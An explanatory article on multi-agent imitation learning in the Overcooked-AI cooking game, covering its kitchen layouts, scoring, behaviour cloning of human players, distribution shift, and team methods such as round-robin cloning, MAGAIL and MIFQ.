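# Testing Multi-Agent Imitation Learning in Cooperative Cooking Games

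## The cooking game and the ideas the tests rest on

Multi-agent imitation learning trains a team of artificial agents on recordings of another team at work. Each recording, or demonstration, stores what a player saw and did at every step. Researchers often test agents for teamwork in Overcooked-AI, a simplified research version of the video game *Overcooked* in which two cooks share a kitchen and a score. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built Overcooked-AI because existing games did not make coordination hard enough for their purposes. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count over 700 papers that use Overcooked to study how agents cope with unfamiliar partners. Their own tests still use the five kitchens from 2019.

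### One soup

The smallest kitchen is Cramped Room. CoGrid, a software library that re-implements the game, prints it as a text map:

```
CCUCC
O   O
C   C
C=C@C
```

U is the pot, O an onion dispenser, = the dish dispenser, @ the serving counter and C a plain counter. The six blank cells are floor. At every time step, each cook takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stand still, or "interact". The effect of "interact" depends on what the cook is holding and which cell the cook is facing. A move towards a counter only turns the cook to face it. A cook can hold one item at a time.

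Suppose one cook does all the work while the other stands in a corner. The working cook starts beside the left onion dispenser, facing it, and uses the interact action to take an onion. The cook then steps right, turns up towards the pot and interacts again to put the onion in, which makes four steps. The next two onions take five steps each because the cook has to walk back, so the third goes in at step 14. The pot starts by itself once it holds three onions, according to HumanCompatibleAI's *Instructions* for human players, and the soup takes 20 steps to cook. The cook fetches a dish, returns to the pot by step 20 and waits 14 steps. At about step 35 the cook scoops up the soup, then moves right and down and interacts to put it on the serving counter at step 38. Both cooks receive 20 points.

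A second cook could use that waiting time, but only one floor cell touches the pot, so the two have to take turns there. They cannot share a cell, and *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) states that if both try to enter the same one at the same moment, neither moves. Two agents that keep trying to enter the cell next to the pot can therefore block each other for the rest of the game.

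### The five kitchens

Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens, called layouts, to pose different difficulties. In Cramped Room, the plan is obvious, but the floor is so tiny that players get in each other's way. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* that players can score well there without much coordination.

Asymmetric Advantages puts each cook in a closed room, with two pots between the rooms that both can reach. In the left room, the onions are far from the pots and the serving counter is close, while the right room has the reverse arrangement. Either cook can make soup alone, but the pair does better if the right-hand cook loads the pots and the left-hand cook delivers. The cooks cannot collide, so the layout tests whether they find these roles.

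Coordination Ring is a corridor one cell wide around a single counter. On CoGrid's map, the corridor has eight cells. A cook reaches both pots from one corner cell and both onion dispensers from the diagonally opposite corner. The walk between those corners is four steps clockwise or anticlockwise, so the map favours neither direction for a cook carrying onions. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) describes the two directions as equally successful, provided that both cooks take the same one. Cooks going in opposite directions meet head-on. *MARS-RA* (2026) places the worst choke points in the same two corners.

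In Forced Coordination, the left cook has the onions and dishes, and the right cook has the pots and the serving counter. Every ingredient has to cross the counter between them. The cooks again can't block each other's way, but if either one is idle, the score is zero.

Counter Circuit is a bigger ring around a long central counter, with the pots, onions, dishes and serving counter on four different sides. One cook can do everything by walking the circuit, but passing onions across the central counter is faster, a plan Carroll and colleagues call non-obvious. The passages are narrow, so the cooks again need to agree on whether to walk clockwise or counterclockwise.

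Forced Coordination is the only layout where a player can't make a soup without their partner. A capable player can score alone in the other four layouts, so an average over all five can partly reflect solo skill.

### Reading a score

Each soup is worth 20 points, so a score of 260 means 13 soups. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents on each original layout by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error aimed at raising the score. Each agent practised with a copy of itself and then played 500 test episodes with that copy. The scores from these episodes give a sense of what good play looks like.

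| Layout | Mean score | Soups, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 13 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 14 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 11 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 10 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 8 |

These figures are no ceiling. With a change to the training, Gessler and colleagues' agents averaged 269 in Coordination Ring.

An episode usually lasts 400 steps, so serving thirteen soups means finishing one about every 31 steps, 20 of which are cooking time. A cook working alone in Cramped Room and repeating the same routine takes 40 steps per soup, which gives about ten soups and 200 points in an episode. A reported score of 200 in Cramped Room could therefore come from a team in which one cook did nothing. In Forced Coordination, a team can score 200 only if both cooks work on every soup.

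Raw scores can't be compared directly across studies because episode lengths vary. Strouse and colleagues ran test episodes of 540 steps and reported deliveries instead of points, while Zhang and colleagues gave human participants 200 steps. Doubling a 200-step score falls slightly short of a 400-step score, because the first soup takes 38 steps to prepare, which is almost a fifth of the shorter episode but less than a tenth of the longer one. Recipes vary too. Strouse and colleagues used tomatoes, and the package page for HumanCompatibleAI's *Overcooked-AI* describes soups of up to three ingredients, whereas the 2019 rules required exactly three onions. Anyone comparing two papers should first check the layout, the recipe and the number of steps.

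### The game on paper

The formal model behind all this is a game with a shared reward. Its general form has the unlovely name of decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. For two players it consists of:

- a set of states *S*, where a state *s* is a full description of the kitchen at one step: where each cook stands and faces, what each holds, what lies on the counters, how full each pot is and how long it has cooked;
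- a set of actions for each player, here six, which makes 36 possible joint actions (*a*¹, *a*²);
- a transition function *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*¹, *a*²), the probability that state *s*′ follows when the players take those actions in state *s*;
- one reward function *R*(*s*, *a*¹, *a*²), whose value goes to both players alike;
- an observation function *O*, which determines what each player sees of the state;
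- a starting state and a horizon *H*, the number of steps in an episode.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Written πⁱ(*a*ⁱ | τⁱ), it gives the probability that player *i* takes action *a*ⁱ after the history τⁱ of everything that player has seen and done so far. The joint policy is the pair π = (π¹, π²). The return is the total reward collected in one episode, and the expected return is its average over many episodes:

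*J*(π¹, π²) = E[ *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_H ]

*J* has two arguments, the agent's policy and its partner's, so a policy has a score only with a particular partner. Reporting that an agent scores 200 is therefore incomplete unless the partner is also specified.

Training algorithms often maximise a slightly different quantity, in which each reward is multiplied by a factor γ for every step of delay. Carroll and colleagues used γ = 0.99, so a delivery 100 steps away is worth about 37% of its 20 points. They also gave small bonuses for useful moves, such as putting an onion in a pot, and reduced these to zero as training went on. A training curve may include the bonuses, but the test score is the plain sum of delivery points.

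The original kitchen is fully observable, meaning each player can see the whole state. The observation function therefore matters little, and a player can choose a good action from the current state without using the history. *OvercookedV2*, a later version of the game, hides parts of the kitchen to make it partially observable.

### Cloning, self-play and convention

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to learn from a demonstration. The recording supplies pairs of what the expert saw and what the expert did next, and a supervised learning algorithm fits a model that predicts the second from the first. The resulting policy is called a clone. "Expert" just means the player on the recording, who in this research is often someone recruited online for a small fee. With six actions to choose from, the problem is ordinary classification. The model assigns a probability to each action, and training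 minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for each recorded step is −log of the probability that the model gave to the expert's move. The loss per step is 1.79 for a model that guesses evenly among the six actions and 0.11 for one that gives the expert's move a probability of 90%.

That procedure doesn't use the reward. A clone learns what the expert did but not whether it helped, so it copies the detours along with the deliveries. Carroll and colleagues remark that imitation typically cannot exceed the demonstrator. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the same limit and adds that small disturbances at test time can carry the team into states that no demonstration covered. This second problem is an instance of distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use. Either cook can cause it for both, since each cook's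 moves are part of what the other sees.

Self-play needs no recordings. The learning algorithm controls both cooks, has them play many thousands of games, and adjusts their joint policy, searching for a pair (π¹, π²) that maximises the return *J*(π¹, π²). But many different pairs can reach the maximum, and the procedure doesn't favour one that a stranger would guess.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, show this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without talking. They score a point if they pick the same lever and nothing otherwise. Strangers can only guess, so they average 0.1. If one lever pays 0.9 instead of 1, two sensible strangers should both pull it, because it is the only one that stands out, and they would score 0.9 every time. Self-play never settles on that lever, because two agents that practise together can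 agree on one of the full-value levers and earn 1.0. Two agents from separate training runs could each have settled on any of the nine full-value levers, so their chance of a match is about 0.11. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the self-play agents scored 1.0 in training and failed entirely with independently trained partners.

A convention is an arbitrary habit that works only if both partners follow it, such as driving on the left or going clockwise in Coordination Ring. Conventions can also govern much smaller choices. Zhang and colleagues trained a set of agents separately by self-play and compared their behavior at a single moment in Counter Circuit, when a cook holding an onion stands just below the right-hand pot, facing left. Some agents tended to move left, while others tended to turn up towards the pot. Either habit is harmless with a partner who shares the agent's training history.

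To expose conventions, researchers pair agents that trained separately, a test called cross-play. They are looking for zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a new partner at the first meeting. A low cross-play score does not prove that the agents' conventions clashed. Gessler and colleagues point out that agents with compatible plans can still fail because small differences in timing or movement lead one of them into situations it never met in training.

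### Why a partner's mistake costs more than an opponent's

Before anyone tried self-play in the cooking game, it had produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker without needing much information about how people play. Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to explain why that success does not carry over to teams. In each tree, the agent first chooses left or right, and then a human moves.

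The first tree is a contest, in which the human wants the agent's payoff to be as low as possible. The agent calculates that going left would let the human give it a very low payoff, so it goes right, where it is guaranteed at least 3 even against the best reply. The human then picks the wrong branch, and the agent gets 7.

In the second tree, both players receive the same payoff. The agent goes left because that branch gives both players 8 if the human then moves correctly. The human makes a mistake here too, and both get 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

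An agent values its own move differently in a contest than when it assumes a perfect teammate. If *u*(*a*, *b*) is the payoff when the agent plays *a* and the human plays *b*, an agent in a contest values *a* at the minimum of *u*(*a*, *b*) over the human's possible replies, so it gets at least that much even when the human plays imperfectly. An agent that assumes a perfect teammate values *a* at the maximum over replies, and the team can only match or fall short of that value if the human does anything else.

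Experiments are needed to find out how much a mistake reduces the payoff, because Carroll and colleagues chose the payoffs in the trees to make their point. With 7 in place of 1, the same mistake would hardly matter. In their experiments, self-play agents did far worse with a clone of human play than with themselves, and an agent trained with such a clone did better.

The situation in the second tree also arises in the kitchen. In Asymmetric Advantages, a human might be standing near the dishes and a finished soup while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. Given the map, the best plan is for the human to turn round and add the onion while the agent delivers the soup. But the human is plainly about to pick up a dish. An agent that assumes a perfect partner still heads for its own dish dispenser, so both cooks fetch a dish for the same soup and neither fills the other pot.

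### Three jobs for a clone

Papers on Overcooked use clones for different purposes, often within one experiment, and much confusion comes from running them together.

The clone can be the player, in which case the research question is whether imitation alone yields a competent cook, and the return is the natural measure. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes such a method. A demonstrator controls one agent at a time while the teammates use what they have learned so far, and cloning then updates each agent from its own recordings.

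The clone can be a training partner, playing alongside a different agent that learns to work with it through reinforcement learning rather than imitation. Carroll and colleagues did this by treating the clone's choices as part of the environment, so the learner faced what looked like a one-player game. The result is an approximate best response, the policy that earns the most with that particular partner. A clone used this way doesn't need to cook especially well, but it should do the kinds of things that real partners do, including the clumsy ones.

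Researchers can also use the clone in place of a person to test a finished agent, in which case it is usually called a human proxy. A proxy is good if agents that do well with it also do well with people, which is a separate question from how many soups the proxy itself can make.

The 2019 study by Carroll and colleagues uses clones in all three roles. They recorded pairs of people playing, randomly split the recordings into two sets and trained clones on each. A clone from one set, BC, was both a player and the training partner for another agent, PPO_BC (PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm). A clone from the other set, H_Proxy, was the test partner for both. The split matters because an agent that trains with its test partner can learn that one clone's quirks. They also deliberately trained an agent with H_Proxy and called its score the "gold standard", a reference for how well an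 agent could do after training with the exact partner it would be tested with.

Later work uses behaviour-cloned agents differently. Strouse and colleagues also split their recordings in two, but their own agent trained only with self-play agents of varying skill and was not paired with a clone until testing. Zhang and colleagues used clones only as test partners, before running tests with 73 real people. An Overcooked paper can therefore rely heavily on behaviour cloning without proposing an agent that learned by imitation.

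A human proxy used to test an agent can itself play poorly. When Carroll and colleagues paired their clones with themselves, most scored about as well as an average person in the first three layouts but clearly worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. An agent's low score with such a proxy may therefore reflect the proxy's poor play, particularly in Forced Coordination, where the agent can't serve a soup without its partner's help. The clones also never adapted, whereas the people in the study learned during an episode to work around an agent's habits, such as by staying out of the one path it would take.

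## Recording expert play and cloning it

The clones that struggled in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit had learned from very little play. Carroll and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, and recorded pairs of them for about 1,200 steps in each layout. They threw out recordings that stopped early or scored very low, which left 12 to 17 per layout. Researchers were still using this dataset in 2026, when Zhang and colleagues trained one set of clones on about 70% of the recordings and another on the other 30%.

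| Layout | Lowest score kept (2019) | Recordings kept (2019) | Zhang and colleagues' two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 220 | 16 | 14 and 5 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 280 | 17 | 14 and 5 |
| Coordination Ring | 150 | 16 | 13 and 5 |
| Forced Coordination | 160 | 12 | 9 and 3 |
| Counter Circuit | 180 | 15 | 13 and 5 |

The totals differ (76 recordings in 2019, 86 in 2026), so a new study should state its own count.

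Carroll and colleagues put the cut-off at roughly what one person could earn alone. In Cramped Room, the cut-off is 220 points, or 11 soups in 1,200 steps, but a lone cook repeating the 40-step routine would make about 30. The cut-off therefore removes people who barely played but keeps many mediocre teams. In Forced Coordination, a lone cook earns nothing, so the 160-point cut-off must have some other basis.

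People also act less often than the game allows. The game runs at ten steps per second, but *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) reports that humans typically take only three or four actions a second, so six or seven of every ten recorded steps show a cook standing still. *VS-Bench* (2025), a test for AI models that read images and text, draws on the same recordings but limits standing still to 10% of its sample. This makes the prediction questions harder, but a clone trained on such a sample would stand still less often than people do.

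Later collections are somewhat larger. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) followed the same procedure on four new layouts and kept 28 to 31 recordings for each. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) added 38 recordings of about 400 steps on another layout. Those 38 recordings total about 15,000 steps, fewer than the 19,000 or so in the 16 long recordings from Cramped Room. But they probably show more than twice as many pairs of people, which matters more if the aim is to capture different ways of playing.

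### Cutting a recording in two

A joint recording stores, at each step *t*, the state *s*ₜ, both players' actions (*a*¹ₜ, *a*²ₜ) and the reward *r*ₜ. Carroll and colleagues split each one into two single-player recordings, one with (*s*ₜ, *a*¹ₜ, *r*ₜ) and the other with (*s*ₜ, *a*²ₜ, *r*ₜ). This doubles the data to about 36,000 steps per layout. It also lets the clone take either cook's place and play with any partner, whereas a model of the joint action would need to control both cooks. The state still includes the partner's position, so the clone can react to the partner.

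Splitting the recordings by player can lose the connection between the two players' choices. Suppose two cooks meet head-on in a corridor. In half the recordings the first cook backs up and the second keeps going, and in the other half they do the opposite, so no recorded pair gets stuck. A clone of either player learns to back up half the time. When two such clones meet, both back up in a quarter of cases and both push forward in another quarter.

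Human players who cannot talk also choose their actions separately, so they must have avoided this problem by relying on what both had already seen, perhaps that one of them gave way the last three times. Two separate policies could reproduce that coordination if each had access to the history of the game. The 2019 clones receive only the current state, so splitting the recordings harms their coordination in a way that it would not for clones with a good memory.

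Carroll and colleagues used one clone as a training partner and another for testing. They split the data between the two by whole joint recordings, which keeps nearly identical consecutive steps from appearing in both groups. With about eight recordings in each group, however, the better players can easily end up in the same group by chance. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* guarded against this by accepting only random splits in which the two groups had similar average rewards.

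Carroll and colleagues trained five clones per group from different random starting points, then picked one from each group by hand. They wanted the examiner to score slightly higher than the training partner, because they expected a clone to play worse than the person it copies. This is a sensible way to imitate the gap between a model and a human, but it also means they partly chose the examiner's skill level.

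### A small network with hand-made inputs

Averaged over *N* recorded steps, the cross-entropy loss is as follows, where φ(*sₙ*) is the list of numbers that describes the state to the network, *aₙ* is what the person did and θ stands for the network's adjustable weights:

*L*(θ) = −(1/*N*) Σ log π_θ(*aₙ* | φ(*sₙ*))

*N* is small here. Eight joint recordings give sixteen single-player ones, with about 19,000 steps in total. Carroll and colleagues set aside 15% of the data for validation, which leaves roughly 16,000 training examples, many of them almost identical to the one before.

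Their reinforcement learning agents receive the kitchen as 20 grids, each the size of the map, or 400 numbers for Cramped Room. The clones receive 64 hand-picked features, including the cook's own position and orientation, whether the counters next to the cook are empty, and the relative positions of the other player, the serving counter, the dispensers and the closest onion, dish and soup. The features also include the closest pot in each condition: empty, holding one onion, holding two, cooking or ready.

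A clone needs less data when its input features are relative positions. If the pot is two cells to the right, the next move is often the same wherever the cook is standing, and a clone can learn this from a few examples. With raw grids, it might need examples from every cell. However, the clone can't use anything the designer left out of these features, such as a second onion slightly farther away than the first.

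The network has two hidden layers of 64 units and about 8,700 adjustable weights. A network this size trains quickly and is less able to memorise individual recordings than a large one. Carroll and colleagues also tried generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a second network to distinguish the policy's play from the expert's and trains the policy, through practice in the game, to make the two harder to distinguish. Cloning did better in their preliminary experiments.

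A low loss doesn't prove that a clone can cook. Suppose people stand still at 65% of steps and divide the rest evenly among the other five actions. A model that always predicts those frequencies, whatever is happening in the kitchen, has a loss of 1.21, compared with 1.79 for an even guess. If it always chose its most likely action, it would match the person 65% of the time but never move. Clones therefore have to be tested in play, and Carroll and colleagues paired each one with a copy of itself for 100 episodes.

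Niemantsverdriet's bachelor's thesis, *Improvements in Imitation Learning for Overcooked* (2023), tested whether different features would help. It repeated the 2019 procedure with a later set of 96 features and then tried five alternatives. Cutting the list to 50 or 54, mostly by removing information about the partner, changed the scores little. The 54-feature version, which included what the partner was holding, did slightly but consistently better than the 50-feature version.

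Two larger versions added the last five actions of both players. They did considerably worse when paired with a self-play agent and a scripted agent, whose habits do not appear in the human recordings. A third version used the full features of the current and previous states, 204 numbers in all, and came close to the standard clone without beating it. So memory did not help with this amount of data, though in principle it could restore what the cut removes. Niemantsverdriet attributes this to the size and quality of the dataset. The experiment can't separate these two causes, since every version learned from the same recordings.

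A more powerful network can learn more from the 2019 recordings. Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026), in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, cloned them with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into an action. Playing with a human proxy, this clone averaged 115.8 points in Cramped Room and 215.8 in Asymmetric Advantages. Their own method, MIMIC, averaged 151.8 and 227.6.

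MIMIC uses a vision-language model to describe what is distinctive about each recorded player's behaviour. A second network learns to generate a numerical version of such a description from recent frames, and the clone receives it along with the current state. This gives the clone some history and something like an intention that lasts for many steps. In a robot task, though, Trivedi and colleagues found that a clone given a random vector instead of the description also outperformed the plain clone, so the content of the descriptions may not account for the whole gain. If their kitchen episodes lasted the usual 400 steps, the score of 151.8 in Cramped Room is below the 200 that one cook working nonstop could score alone.

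Scores also don't show how much of the variety in human play a clone misses. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared the 2019 recordings with games played by clones, measuring each player's share of the deliveries and of the onions placed in pots. In Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, people divided the work in ways the clones never did.

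### Getting stuck

Carroll and colleagues noticed that their clones sometimes repeated an action that had no effect, such as walking into each other. This happens because a failed move leaves the state and its features unchanged, so the network returns the same probabilities.

If two clones block each other and each gives the blocked move a probability of 95%, there is about a 90% chance at each step that both repeat it, and it takes about ten steps on average before either does anything else. If both always choose their most likely action, they never stop. Carroll and colleagues saw something similar in a separate experiment with planning agents, where they made every player choose its most likely action to keep the computation manageable. The agents often got stuck in loops for the rest of the episode.

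Their remedy was a hard-coded rule that makes a clone take a random action when it has been stuck in the same position for three or more steps. As far as they could tell, the rule did not otherwise change the clones' behaviour much. However, the rule as described could also interrupt a cook who is standing still to wait for soup. Anyone comparing clones should check whether the code includes such a rule, because if it does, part of the score comes from behaviour that no human demonstrated.

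Random moves can't help a clone that hasn't learned the plan. A soup in Forced Coordination takes four handovers (three onions and a dish), and each requires one clone to put the item down and the other to pick it up. In Counter Circuit, the efficient plan also depends on handovers. Niemantsverdriet's standard clone was again weak in these two layouts. Forced Coordination has the fewest recordings, which may partly explain the weakness there, but Counter Circuit has only one fewer than Cramped Room.

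### What a one per cent error rate does

Distribution shift starts with a clone's own mistakes. If a clone has a 1% chance of departing from the expert's choice at each step, independently of other steps, its chance of completing 400 steps without an error is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%. The chance that two such clones both do so is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 0.03%, if their errors are also independent of each other.

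How bad this is depends on what happens after the first error. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the pessimistic case, in which a policy never recovers and earns nothing in the remaining steps. With an error rate of ε per step, the first error comes at step *t* with probability ε(1 − ε)^(*t*−1). If ε is 1%, a single clone would complete about 97 steps on average before its first error, and a pair would complete about 49 before either clone made one. Since a lone cook needs 38 steps for the first soup, a pair that never recovered would serve about one soup per episode.

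Real clones serve far more soups than that. Trivedi and colleagues' plain clone and its partner averaged nearly six soups in Cramped Room, though they are very unlikely to have predicted human key presses with 99% accuracy. Most errors in this game must therefore be recoverable.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives bounds for both cases. In general, a clone with error rate ε on the expert's states can lose the equivalent of up to *T*²ε more steps than the expert over an episode of *T* steps. With *T* = 400 and ε = 0.01, that is 1,600 steps, four times the length of the episode, so the bound gives no useful guarantee. The second bound is *uT*ε, where *u* is the largest loss one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If *u* is four steps, the bound is 16 steps.

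In the kitchen, *u* is often small. A cook who steps the wrong way wastes that step and the step back, and a cook who picks up the wrong item can put it on a counter. Onions are the only ingredient, so nobody can spoil a soup by adding the wrong one. A wrong move can do more harm when another player is waiting for an item or wants the same cell.

The second bound, however, counts errors in the states that the clone itself visits, whereas ordinary cloning measures them in the expert's states. The expert may need only two steps to recover from a position the clone has never seen, but the clone may not know those steps. In a team, one clone's mistake puts both clones in an unfamiliar position.

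Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, prove a strong version of this point. They construct a game in which a learned joint policy matches the expert's exactly in every state the expert reaches. When one player deviates, the game enters a state that no demonstration contains. The expert would have responded well there, but the learned policy may not, and even unlimited recordings of the expert team would not show the right response. Tang and colleagues consider players who deviate for their own benefit. A cook with a shared reward has no such motive, but one who makes mistakes or has unfamiliar habits can also take the team into unrecorded states.

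*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that without further assumptions, no method can avoid losses that grow with the square of the episode length. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show that cloning with the cross-entropy loss can reduce this to linear growth if the expert always does the same thing in the same state and the learner uses one rule for all time steps that can represent the expert's. The kitchen clones do use one rule for the whole episode, but people vary their choices, and a network with 64 inputs may not be able to represent what they do. For experts who act partly at random, Foster and colleagues find that quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless something like recoverability holds. Their result supports using the cross-entropy loss but gives no guarantee for the 2019 clones.

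### Who gives the demonstrations

Pairs of people are the natural source of demonstrations for a two-player game. Their recordings include hesitations, collisions and recoveries, which are useful training data because the clone will run into problems too. But recording people is slow and expensive, and different pairs may settle on different conventions.

Trained agents can supply unlimited recordings. They can also label new situations with the action they would take, which makes DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) practical. Ross and colleagues introduced this method, in which the learner plays, the expert labels each situation that comes up, and the learner trains on all the labels collected so far. After a few rounds, the data include the learner's own mistakes and their corrections. If researchers only record a skilled team, however, the clone sees few mistakes, and it also copies the arbitrary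 habits the agents formed in training.

Carroll and colleagues suggest a version of DAgger with people, in which researchers periodically record humans playing with the latest agent and retrain the human model on the new games.

A third possibility is to have one person control the agents in turn. Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025), in *R2BC*, propose this for robot teams, because a single operator can't steer several robots well at once. The name stands for Round-Robin Behavior Cloning, and the loop works as follows:

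1. Give every agent a starting policy and an empty store of demonstrations.
2. Reset the task. The expert controls agent 1 for one episode while all the others follow their current policies.
3. Save what agent 1 observed and what the expert made it do in agent 1's own store.
4. Do the same for agent 2, and so on through the team.
5. At regular intervals, retrain each agent by cloning on its own store, then continue with the improved teammates.

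The early teammates are clumsy, so the expert has to work around their mistakes, and the data includes those corrections. This only partly resembles DAgger, because agent 1 makes no mistakes of its own while the expert controls it. Its dataset therefore contains examples of coping with teammates' errors, but not of undoing the errors agent 1 will make itself.

Mattson and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, not in Overcooked. In these tasks, two or three agents move continuously through a flat space: reaching separate goals without colliding, balancing a package on a line, steering a linked mass down a corridor, and pushing a heavy package. The loss was the squared difference between the expert's action and the agent's, so a version for Overcooked, which has six discrete actions, would need cross-entropy or a similar loss.

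In the simulations, a trained policy served as the expert. The main comparison was with joint cloning, in which one central network learns from recordings of that expert controlling the whole team. Over ten training runs per method, R2BC equalled or beat joint cloning in all four tasks and performed about as well as DAgger. R2BC also had a smaller gap between its loss on the demonstrations and its loss in play, as one would expect if the clumsy teammates reduce distribution shift.

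Part of the advantage over joint cloning seems to come from training a separate network for each agent. When Mattson and colleagues did this with the expert's joint recordings, the result was significantly better than joint cloning in two tasks and about equal in the other two. Letting the teammates learn still mattered, since versions in which they stood still or moved at random throughout the recording phase worked unreliably.

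The physical tests used three small wheeled robots and two tasks, navigation and pushing a block. The researchers themselves gave 240 demonstrations per method and task, steering simulated robots with game controllers. For joint cloning, one person had to control all three robots at once and often attended to only one or two of them. R2BC earned 3.25 times the reward of joint cloning in navigation and 5.9 times in block pushing. The difference was statistically significant in block pushing (*p* = 0.013) but not in navigation (*p* = 0.077). Each average covers only five starting positions.

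These results are good evidence for the method when one person has to teach a whole team. They are weaker evidence for using it in a two-cook kitchen, where researchers can seat two people at two keyboards, because the robot tests did not compare the method with that setup. Forced Coordination would also be an awkward layout to start with, because an expert playing the right-hand cook can't demonstrate a delivery until the left-hand clone has learned to pass onions and dishes. The first rounds would therefore teach the right-hand cook little beyond waiting.

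## Imitation methods made for teams

Round-robin recording changes where the demonstrations come from, but the policies still learn by plain cloning. Each policy learns to predict single moves, is not trained on where those moves lead, and treats every partner alike. Several methods address one of these two weaknesses, and another uses the task's reward to improve on the clones.

### Matching whole games

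To counter distribution shift, adversarial imitation compares whole games instead of single moves. The quantity it tries to match is the occupancy measure, which counts how often a policy π reaches state *s* and takes action *a* there, with later steps counting less:

ρ_π(*s*, *a*) = π(*a* | *s*) Σₜ γᵗ P(*s*ₜ = *s* | π)

A learner that drifts into unfamiliar states has the wrong ρ even if its choices in familiar states are perfect. The learner has to play the game to measure its own ρ, so this kind of method needs a simulator as well as recordings.

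GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) does this for one agent. Song, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, extended it to several, and the result is known as MAGAIL. Each agent *i* has a policy and a discriminator *D*ᵢ, a network that estimates the probability that a given move came from the learner and not the expert. Training adjusts the discriminators to maximise the following sum and the policies to minimise it:

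E_learners[ Σᵢ log *D*ᵢ(*s*, *a*ᵢ) ] + E_experts[ Σᵢ log(1 − *D*ᵢ(*s*, *a*ᵢ)) ]

The policies affect only the first term, so −log *D*ᵢ works as a reward. A move earns 0.11 if the discriminator gives a 90% probability that it came from the learner, and 0.69 if that probability is 50%, meaning the discriminator can't tell the learner from the demonstrator. Reinforcement learning trains the policies to increase this reward. The discriminators then train on the new games, and the cycle repeats without ever using the real score.

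In the cooperative variant, all agents share one reward, so a single discriminator classifies the team's joint move. This should help with the corridor problem from the previous section, where two separately trained clones sometimes both back up. Each cook's step back looks normal on its own, but the two steps never occur together in the recordings, and a discriminator that receives both moves can detect that.

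The theory behind the method requires each learner to be judged while it plays with expert teammates. These experts aren't available during training, so in practice the learners play with one another, and one cook's poor play affects the states in which the other is judged.

Song and colleagues tested MAGAIL on simple tasks in which dots move around a plane. In one, a stationary "speaker" that knows the target has to guide a moving "listener" that can't see it. MAGAIL's cooperative variant reached expert level with 200 demonstrations of 50 steps each, while plain cloning fell far short even with 400. In a harder task, walking robots carried a long plank over bumpy ground after learning from ten demonstrations on flat ground with heavier weights. Cloned agents failed 39.8% of the time and MAGAIL agents 26.2%.

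These results seem to conflict with Carroll and colleagues' preliminary finding that cloning beat single-agent GAIL at modelling people. But the expert in the dot tasks was a formula, which presumably behaves consistently, unlike human cooks.

MIFQ (multi-agent inverse factorised Q-learning) does away with the discriminator. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2024), in *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning*, blame the contest between two networks for making adversarial training unstable. Their method learns one function per agent, *Q*ᵢ(*o*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ), which scores each action given what the agent observes. Everything else follows from it:

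- the value of an observation, *V*ᵢ(*o*ᵢ) = log Σₐ exp *Q*ᵢ(*o*ᵢ, *a*);
- the policy, πᵢ(*a* | *o*ᵢ) = exp(*Q*ᵢ(*o*ᵢ, *a*) − *V*ᵢ(*o*ᵢ));
- the implied reward, *r*ᵢ = *Q*ᵢ(*o*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) − γ E[*V*ᵢ(*o*ᵢ′)], where *o*ᵢ′ is the next observation.

If one of six actions has a *Q* of 3 and the others have a *Q* of 0, *V* is 3.22 and the agent picks that action 80% of the time.

One could learn a single *Q* for the whole team, but the number of joint actions explodes. Two cooks have 36, and ten agents with six actions each would have about 60 million. One could also train each agent separately, which ignores how their choices depend on each other. MIFQ keeps the separate functions and joins them during training through two small "mixing" networks, *M*_R and *M*_V. The quantity to minimise is

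*J* = Σ_demos *M*_R(−*r*₁, …, −*r*ₘ) + (1 − γ) E[ *M*_V(*V*₁, …, *V*ₘ) ]

where the second term is taken at the start of the game. The first term falls when the demonstrated moves have high implied rewards. The second keeps the values at the start low, which stops training from simply inflating every reward.

Two further networks read the full state and set the mixing weights, so the agents' values can be combined differently in different situations. The weights are never negative, so raising one agent's value can't lower the team's. Bui and colleagues prove that *J* is then convex in the *Q* values, so it has no false minima where training could settle. They also show that if the mixing is a fixed weighted sum, the method is equivalent to training each agent separately. After training, each agent acts on its own observations, without the mixing networks.

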